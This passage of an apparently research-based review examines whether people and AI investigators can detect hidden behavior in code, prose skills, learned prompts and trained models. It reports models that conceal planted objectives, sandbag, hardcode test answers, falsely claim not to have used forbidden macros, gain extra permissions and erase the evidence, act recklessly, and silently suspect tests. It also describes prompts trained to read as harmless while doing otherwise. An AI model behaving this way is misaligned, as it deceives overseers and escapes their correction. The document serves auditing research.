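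*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game using either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Half of the questions tested recall, such as which functions the code contained, and a reviewer could look those details up in the file. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on the questions closest to prediction, which asked what would happen if a piece of code changed.

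*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial that tested whether people learn a new tool while using AI. Fifty-two developers completed two tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, with questions on debugging, reading code and concepts. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

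The quiz measures skills that a reviewer needs, but it doesn't test whether people can find faults in the code the AI gave them. Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86%, while the three groups that relied most on the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The 26 people were spread over six approaches, so each average rests on about four people. The same paper describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a test taken without AI.

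Qiao and colleagues found no significant change in understanding when 15 graduate students used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, although the students completed more of their work. However, every student worked on the same program, first without Copilot and then with it. Their growing familiarity with the program should have raised the second score, so Copilot could have reduced their understanding even though the scores did not change significantly.

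Surveys can only show how programming with AI feels. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI, but reported almost no change in finding and fixing bugs.

The assistants in the experiments by Oertel, Balepur, and Shen and Tamkin were much weaker than current models. A better assistant might write clearer code, and Balepur and colleagues found that people understood more when the agent's code was simpler. But a better assistant might also give people less reason to read the code.

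### Which features of code help a reader

The best-supported advice is to replace particular confusing patterns with plain equivalents. In the refund example, that means adding parentheses to get `approved or (amount < 50 and returned)`. The experiments measured whether people could predict a program's output, so we can only infer that the change would also help them find planted faults. But it would prevent an attacker from hiding a fault by relying on readers to misgroup the conditions.

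The evidence that meaningful names and useful comments help programmers understand code is weaker, and comes mostly from watching and interviewing developers. The reliability of names and comments also depends on who wrote them.

Other familiar rules rest mainly on custom. Gopstein (2017), in *Atoms of Confusion*, notes that style guides typically reflect opinions and anecdotes. Some permit patterns that confused programmers in the experiments. For example, the GNU project's coding standard accepts assignments inside the condition of a `while` loop, which had a large effect on errors (0.52). Redundant lines and arithmetic on pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) had no significant effect in short programs. Limits on complexity or line length may make code easier to test or maintain, but Scalabrino's results give little reason to expect that they help a reviewer understand a procedure.

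## Experiments on reading prose instructions

Software teams have long checked for gaps and contradictions in requirements specifications, which set out what a system must do before anyone programs it. Experiments with these documents give some idea of how many faults people find in a written procedure. They can't show whether a reader can predict what an agent will do with one, because that also depends on how a language model interprets the text.

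### Finding faults in requirements documents

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three ways of reading specifications in an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Participants worked in teams of three. Each person read a specification alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to pool its findings.

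One specification was 24 pages long and described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The other was 31 pages long and described a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. All of these faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them. Some were omissions, such as a missing function, and others were ambiguous, inconsistent or incorrect statements.

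Every reader received a list of fault types. The three methods differed in what else they got:

- Ad hoc readers got nothing more.
- Checklist readers got detailed questions, the same for everyone, such as whether the document defines all interfaces clearly.
- Scenario readers got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and each team member had a different class.

| Participants | Faults found by teams using ad hoc reading or a checklist | Faults found by teams using scenarios |
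|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 51% |
| Professionals | 21% | 38% |

Scenarios helped both groups, although the professionals' 38% comes from only four inspections. Even with scenarios, professional teams missed about three faults in five. Checklists were no better than ad hoc reading, which agrees with what Braz and colleagues found for code. Porter and Votta attribute this to the checklists' general questions, which come with no concrete method for answering them.

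The scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did, yet teams using the scenarios found more faults overall. For a refund manual, one scenario might be to list every instruction that applies to a particular customer, account or product and find the shop policy that requires each one. That would turn up the line about account 80417 even if its author had worded it as a routine detail. Nobody has tested this scenario, and it would miss any hidden aim that doesn't single out a particular customer, account or product.

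The team meetings added nothing on average. In their meetings, the professional teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that people forgot some faults and let colleagues talk them out of others. An overseer who uses several reviewers would therefore benefit from keeping each person's written findings as well as the list the group agrees on.

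Experience with software may not make someone a better reader of prose, so a company's programmers may not be the best people to review its prose skills. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, studied more than 70 professionals at Microsoft, and Albayrak and Carver (2014) repeated the study with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey. In both studies, inspectors with a degree related to software engineering were less effective at inspecting requirements. These inspectors may fill gaps in a document from their own knowledge without noticing, but this is a guess, and people with different degrees also differ in other ways.

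These figures can't be compared closely enough with the 65% of developers who found the SQL injection, or the 67% of planted faults that people found in unfamiliar Java methods, to show that documents are harder to inspect than code. The SQL figure is the share of people who found one fault in about 140 lines, while the specification figures are the share of dozens of faults that a team found in 24 or 31 pages. If a team of three found 21% of the faults, its average member found between 7% (if no two members found the same fault) and 21% (if they all found the same ones), leaving aside the small effect of the meetings. Porter and Votta also report no false alarm rate.

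Only the overview of each specification was in ordinary prose, and the rest used a formal notation based on tables. The results are good evidence that people miss many faults in long technical documents, and that a specific reading procedure helps. They don't show whether prose is easier or harder to inspect than code. To test that, an experimenter would have to put the same faults into the same procedure in both forms.

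### From the text to the agent's behavior

A reader who finds every fault in a manual may still be unable to say what the agent will do. Consider three invented instructions:

> 1. Resolve every complaint in the first conversation.
> 2. Ask a manager before paying a refund of $50 or more.
> 3. Make sure the order belongs to the customer.

A customer asks for 60 dollars when no manager is on duty. The first instruction calls for a decision now and the second for a delay, and the manual doesn't rank them. It also doesn't cover orders that belong to the customer's husband. A careful reader can spot both problems, but what happens will depend only on the model's own tendencies.

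Prose instructions can also omit the order of steps. Leung and colleagues give the example of a clinical protocol in which "stabilize the patient" and "review insurance coverage" must both come before surgery. Unless the protocol specifies which comes first, an agent could review the insurance before stabilizing the patient. They recommend making any order that matters explicit, and also describe a stronger measure, in which software checks each action the agent proposes against the required order and rejects violations. Where such a check exists and works, a reader can rely on the order regardless of the model's tendencies, because code enforces it.

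A model may not follow an instruction even when it is clear. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and four language models pairs of sentences with an instruction between them. The usual task for such pairs is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, but some instructions were misleading and asked for something else. One item asked whether two sentences about rabbits had many words in common. They did, but the second didn't follow from the first, so the answer showed which task the reader was doing.

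People did what the instruction asked. The models T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do the usual task instead, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but not consistently. For example, when the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always judged whether one followed from the other. These models are far less capable than current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents disobey instructions today. It does show how someone reading the instructions can be wrong about what a model will do, because these models had a default task that the instructions didn't mention.

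Even rare lapses add up over a long procedure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent follows any given step 98% of the time, and that a lapse on one step makes a lapse on another no more or less likely. The chance that it follows all ten steps of a procedure is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A reader who expects the agent to follow the whole procedure would be wrong in 18% of runs. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate:

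| Assumed rate for each step | Chance of following all ten |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Lapses may not be independent. If they always occurred together, because the agent sometimes ignored the whole file, it would follow all ten steps in 98% of runs. If no two ever occurred in the same run, it would do so in 80%. The agent might also follow each instruction less reliably when it has more of them, so a rate measured on single instructions could overestimate its reliability on a long manual. The steps also differ in importance, since the agent pays out money if it fails to ask the manager but does no harm if it fails to thank the customer.

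### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

Another way to predict a model's answers is to read its explanation of an earlier answer. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

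With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Since guessing would be right about half the time, people became quite sure of predictions that were only moderately better than guesses. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. No group saw the questions twice without the explanations, so this can't be ruled out.

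The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the new question, and helped less when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Explanations sometimes misled volunteers. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, then abandoned a correct prediction and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

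Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Tests that use a model in place of a human reader, like the one Bashir and colleagues proposed for programs, may therefore misjudge how well people would do.

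The experiment tests explanations, not stored instructions. The model wrote each explanation about one answer, and that text had no influence on its answer to the next question. A skill file is part of the model's input and is meant to steer it, so people may well predict an agent better from its instructions than from its explanations. But the experiment gives a reason to measure directly how accurately people predict from instructions, because readable text can make people feel they understand a model much better than they do.

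### Learned prompts whose text misleads

With an ordinary skill file, the reviewer and the model at least start from the same words, but some prompts aren't written in words. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and works with the vectors from then on. Developers can skip the words and use training to find vectors that make the model do a task well. These vectors are called a *continuous prompt*. To read one, people usually replace each vector with the token whose own vector is nearest.

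Suppose, as a simplified example, that each token is represented by one number, with "pay" at 1.0 and "refuse" at 2.0. If learned values are read as the nearest token, any value below 1.5 reads as "pay", so 1.4 looks the same to the reviewer as 1.0. But the model receives 1.4 and may respond quite differently than it would to 1.0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can differ in many more ways that the reviewer can't see.

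Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to find prompts that read as one thing and do another. They trained each prompt to minimize two quantities at once:

total = error on the task + γ × distance from a chosen text

The tasks were five kinds of text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to these tasks: 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The number γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt toward the chosen text. With γ at 0.01 and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the prompts generally read as the chosen text with at least 94% overlap and lost at most 2% of their accuracy. On one dataset, the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. One prompt that sorted news stories by topic read as an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion.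 Another, which rated film reviews, read as a line of computer code.

Prompts that had to read as a true description of their task lost about as much accuracy as those that had to read as irrelevant text. A sensible reading is therefore no evidence that a prompt does what it appears to do. Larger models lost less accuracy, at least within the GPT-2 family, where the loss on one task fell from 1.2% in the smallest model to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a résumé-ranking prompt that discriminates against a minority, and reassure customers by showing them that it reads as harmless.

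In 2026, researchers began storing agents' skills this way. Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSkill*, start from a written skill, convert it to vectors and add a small learned change:

p = p₀ + Δp

Here p₀ stands for the vectors of the original text and Δp for the change to them. Training adjusts Δp and leaves the model's weights fixed. In one experiment, the skill was for simulated household chores and took up 2,806 vectors. The model succeeded in 44 of 134 games before training and 91 afterwards. All 2,806 vectors still had the same nearest tokens as before, so someone who read the skill by the usual method would have seen no difference.

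Three further tests showed that the improvement came from the learned change itself. When Tao and colleagues replaced each trained vector with that of its nearest token, success fell back to the original 44 games. Half of the learned change gave 87 successes, while a random change of the same size gave 49. The skill became misleading as a by-product of ordinary training that started from text, whereas Khashabi and colleagues had to train for a mismatch deliberately.

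Such skills have practical advantages. In question-answering tests, Tao and colleagues replaced documents of 407 to 2,035 tokens with 32 vectors, which outperformed the best written skill on two of the three tasks. Results on agent tasks were mixed, and the vectors did much worse than the text on spreadsheets. In *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, Jiang and Wang (2026) later trained a short prompt that outperformed the full written skill on spreadsheet tasks too.

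Jiang and Wang ran the same model with and without the written skill and compared its predictions for each next token in successful runs. The 10% of positions where the skill mattered most accounted for 96% of its benefit. An auditor could use a similar comparison to find where a skill changes an agent's behavior and concentrate there, although it would cover only the situations the auditor had thought to run.

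Tao and colleagues suggest keeping the written skill on file for people to audit while the agent uses the vectors. They caution that the text doesn't fully explain what the vectors do. Like a model's weights, the vectors could contain the exception for account 80417 even if the manual on file did not. Someone who ran the agent on both versions would find the exception only by trying that account. So a skill stored as vectors is better treated as a learned policy, even if its maker displays it as prose.

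### The missing experiment on prose skills

None of the experiments above asked people to look for a hidden aim in a skill file or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The specifications contained accidental faults, and the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study read explanations. This is the main gap in the case that prose is easy to audit. Written skills are inspectable, as Chen and colleagues say, in the sense that people can see the words (except characters that don't show on a screen), but we can't infer from this how often a reader notices that one sentence is there for a bad reason.

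Prose could plausibly be either easier or harder to inspect than code. Far more people can read English than Python, and a reviewer who knows the shop's business may see at once that a sentence makes no commercial sense. But code has to contain a specific condition that identifies the favored customer, while a prose skill can leave that to the model. An instruction such as "For long-standing partners, earlier approvals carry over to new requests" sounds like normal business practice and contains no account number to search for, yet it may apply to only one customer.

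Software has difficulty judging the risks of a skill file from its text alone. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (2026) tested software that assesses a skill's risks before it runs. It measured performance by macro F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, then averages the result over the categories. A perfect reviewer would score 1. The software scored 0.409 with the full text of the skill file, and 0.509 when it also had a structured description of the skill's steps and the resources it uses. Human readers might also do better with such a description, or they might trust it and read the original less carefully.

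An experiment could settle much of this at moderate cost. Researchers would write one procedure as prose and as code, and plant the same exception in both. Some readers would get a clean copy, to measure false alarms, and some would be warned that the file might contain a hidden aim. The researchers would also need to run an agent on the doctored prose, because a planted sentence that doesn't change the agent's behavior isn't a fair test of whether readers can find a danger. Combining the two forms, clean and doctored copies, and the presence or absence of a warning gives eight groups. With 96 readers in each, or 768 in all, the margin of error on each group's rate would be at most about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect differences as large as those that Braz and colleagues found between instructions for reviewing code.

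## Blind audits of trained models with planted behavior

Researchers have run blind audits on trained networks, an experiment that is missing for prose skills. In a blind audit, researchers train an unwanted behavior into a language model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behavior is, and count how often the auditors find it. The auditors are people in some audits and AI models in others. Black-box tools use only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change the numbers inside the model.

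### Why nobody reads weights as text

A weight has no meaning by itself because its effect depends on billions of other weights. Auditors therefore mostly study *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. A language model produces a long list of them for each token at each layer, or stage of calculation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

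Activations are easier to work with than weights because many concepts correspond to a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that appears when the concept is active. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), adding a concept's direction to the activations strengthens the concept, and subtracting the direction suppresses it.

Suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation. The direction for "refund" is (1, 0), for "complaint" (0, 1) and for "favored customer" (0.7, 0.7). Neither number stands for one concept, because a favored customer raises both. An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could mean a favored customer or a weak mixture of refund and complaint. Real models have the same ambiguity on a far larger scale.

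### How the main tools work

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to resolve the ambiguity. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a few items on a long list of learned directions, called features:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero. In the toy model, representing (0.7, 0.7) takes one feature if it means a favored customer and two if it means a refund and a complaint, so the autoencoder would favor the first reading. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Labeling can be difficult, and the features may not include the concept an auditor needs.

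After its last layer, a language model converts the activation into a score for every token it might write next. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion at an earlier layer. If the vector for "pay" is (1, 0) and the vector for "refuse" is (0, 1), an activation of (2, 0.5) scores 2 for "pay" and 0.5 for "refuse", so an auditor can see that "pay" is ahead before the model answers. The result is a list of single tokens, so it is poorly suited to expressing a statement like "account 80417 is exempt".

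With a *steering vector*, the auditor changes the activations and watches what happens. She runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as pairs with an honest and a dishonest answer, and subtracts one average activation from the other. If the honest average is (3, 1) and the dishonest one (1, 2), the vector v is (2, −1). She then adds a multiple of it while the model answers a new question:

new activation = old activation + α × v

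The number α sets the steering strength. If steering produces an admission of something absent from the ordinary model's answers, the auditor has a lead that still needs to be confirmed.

Other tools are language models that describe activations in words. One kind, the *activation oracle*, receives an activation and a question, such as whether the model is hiding a word, and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles trained only on simple tasks could retrieve secrets from models trained to conceal them. But the question can prompt an oracle to make something up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

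Their alternative, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair for a close match:

score = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the pair's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached 0.6 to 0.8. This training does not reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that does not appear in the text. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and they trust claims more when they recur over several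 neighboring tokens.

### Human teams looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams of people audit a model with a planted objective. The model had learned to do whatever it expected *reward models* to score highly, even when this didn't serve the user. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

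According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers planted the behavior by first training the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reason for doing so.

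*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. That is impressive given that they started without knowing what to look for, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. Three successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

The success also didn't come from interpretability alone. The teams used sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this audit in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. In their own later audits, an AI investigator could search the documents from the first stage of training. It often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented study almost immediately. An auditor with the shop's training records could similarly search them for account numbers,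 but a shop that bought its agent from a vendor might never see those records.

In another audit by people, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than they can on tests, and had a second team look for them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that none of ten detection methods, including black-box and white-box ones, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

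### An AI investigator and 56 models

Human audits are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't audit the same model blind again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular situations, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each behavior in four ways, producing 56 models.

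The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it had to submit ten guesses. Another language model then judged whether any of them described the planted behavior. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 for each audited model.

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behavior |
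|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of user messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User-message sampling has it write the user's next turn, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. All three are black-box tools that can reveal what the model hides when it answers as an assistant. In their basic form, they did not help the investigator, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Success rates rose when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

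An investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is correct, so a 58% success rate can overstate how often its main conclusion is right. Every audited model had a planted behavior, so the audits measured detection rates but not false alarm rates. An overseer who used this method on a collection of skills would also have to check ten suspicions about each harmless skill.

Many of the 14 behaviors are also easier to encounter than the exception for customer 80417. The investigator reliably found flattery by chatting with the models, because they flatter people in ordinary answers.

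### The effect of how the behavior got in

Sheshadri and colleagues planted half of the behaviors with demonstrations and half with documents. The demonstrations were 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 reports of fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away. A stronger method also penalized its earlier confessions. The average effect of adding one of five white-box tools to ordinary chat depended on both choices:

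| How the behavior was planted | Training against confessing | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

The success of black-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion with generated prompts found 86.6% of behaviors in the group in the first row, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. A model trained on documents is likely to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so this tool suits these models unusually well. In the group in the last row, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. The overall lead of black-box tools therefore comes largely from the document-trained models, which make up half of the benchmark.

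The planted behavior also affects how much auditing tools help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with biases planted in clinical tasks. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it.) All three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but on models biased about age, steering lowered the share of biases found by 21 percentage points.

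### Evidence the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's results. In some cases, though, the evidence did help. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features connected with AI governance, and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the black-box tools that used generated prompts, it identified the behavior in 15 runs.

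No white-box tool helped with the model that favored Anthropic's staff. But when the sampling tool made that model write user messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The investigator often didn't use a tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the investigator never used it. In other runs, a tool misled the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. The investigator also misread good evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features in that model related to the input and output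 formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A stronger investigator would probably do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best current models. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But people can have the same trouble, as participants in the apartment-price experiments did with the visible formula.

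### Newer ways to put hidden behavior into words

Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that AI investigators auditing the model with the invented Oxford study succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on text that included the planted documents, and failed otherwise. This raised the suspicion that the autoencoder was an indirect way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that route. They trained a natural language autoencoder only on generic text and gave it to an investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations across the answer. Some descriptions referred to the behavior as a known bias of reward models. Investigators with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to training data,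 while a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a tool can read a hidden objective from a network's internals, but the audit wasn't fully blind, because the researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the objective behind them, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the investigators found. It mainly helped them connect odd behavior they had already seen to a cause.

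Shenoy and colleagues instead trained models to report on themselves. They planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small set of extra weights, called an *introspection adapter*, to make each copy describe its own behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new copy with an unknown behavior.

On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure for text completion with generated prompts is 58.0%, which leaves the adapter almost no lead. The adapter helped more on a copy of the model with the invented Oxford study. Across 100 questions, that model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but they never revealed the objective that tied the biases together.

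Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on sandbagging models on which ten earlier methods had failed. Some form of sandbagging was mentioned in 33.0% of its answers about these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference is real but gives only weak evidence about any one model. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such answer would raise the probability that a model sandbags from 10% to about 19%. Asking more questions about a model would help only if the false reports didn't all come from the same few models.

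For a shop that buys a fine-tuned agent, training a new autoencoder for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an existing one still works. It applied autoencoders trained on the original models to twelve fine-tuned versions, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. A common objection to such tools is that they may just rewrite the text the model is processing. They couldn't have copied the secret word, because the models never said it, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

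*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes a version that reads many layers at once, draws on earlier positions in the text, and is penalized for false claims in a short final stage of training. It did better on most of the paper's tests, and its checkable claims were substantially more accurate. With longer training, descriptions improved on every test at first, but some later became less useful for auditing even as they got better at rebuilding activations. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor needs.

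### Internals in audits before release

Anthropic also uses these tools to audit new commercial models, in which nobody has planted a behavior. It describes findings in *system cards*, the documents in which laboratories report their tests of a model.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning the other language long before the answer switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

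In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method, which traces the features that influence an answer, supported this.

Some findings bear more directly on concealment. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training exercise in which the model was instructed not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of the same model also found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and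 then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented this cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out.

The tools also detect signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never stated this suspicion. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could mislead an auditor who reads only its answers.

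These audits have no known answers to check the findings against. The faulty training examples confirmed one description, but nobody can look up whether a model really believed it was in a test. The researchers could only check that the measure moved in the expected direction, for example that it fell or stayed the same when they made a test more realistic. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less suspicion than the model had openly written, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. System cards therefore show that examining a model's internals can produce useful leads on real models, but they can't show what share of real problems this kind of audit finds.

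### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can train a network that is easier to read instead of decoding an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that the vast majority of their weights are exactly zero. For a given task, the researchers looked for the *circuit*, the small part of the network that is enough to perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed equally well.

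A researcher must choose a task before she can find a circuit, which is awkward if she is looking for a behavior she doesn't know about. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this by explaining one weight at a time. It collects the contexts associated with a weight, has a language model propose descriptions of them, and uses the description that scores best as the weight's label. In principle, a reviewer could then search the labels for anything that doesn't belong in a refund rule, much as she would search a file.

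The main obstacle is that sparse models are, according to the 2025 paper, extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. That rules them out for a general agent, but perhaps not for a narrow learned policy that only decides on refunds. A decision tree might do that job just as well, though, and people can already predict a tree's behavior fairly accurately. The researchers also hope to train sparse models as readable stand-ins for existing models. An auditor who relied on a stand-in would need to know that it copied the exception for customer 80417 as well as the ordinary rule.

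### From planted behavior to behavior that arises by itself

An audit of a model with a planted behavior can be scored because the answer is known, but planting may leave traces that a natural behavior wouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models (about a billion parameters) one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

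Even so, white-box tools found some quirks much more easily than others. Activation oracles identified 41.1% of the quirks that the researchers had trained in directly, but only 16.3% in new models trained to imitate the first models' outputs, even though these copies showed the quirks about as often. Blending quirks into the developer's own training data, instead of adding them afterward, is closer to how an unwanted behavior would arise by accident. Those quirks also tended to be hard to find, and the oracles identified 10.8% of them. The strongest results generally required a comparison with the original model, which auditors of a new commercial model often don't have.

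Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviors that models already had, rather than planting new ones. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names had evidently misled it.

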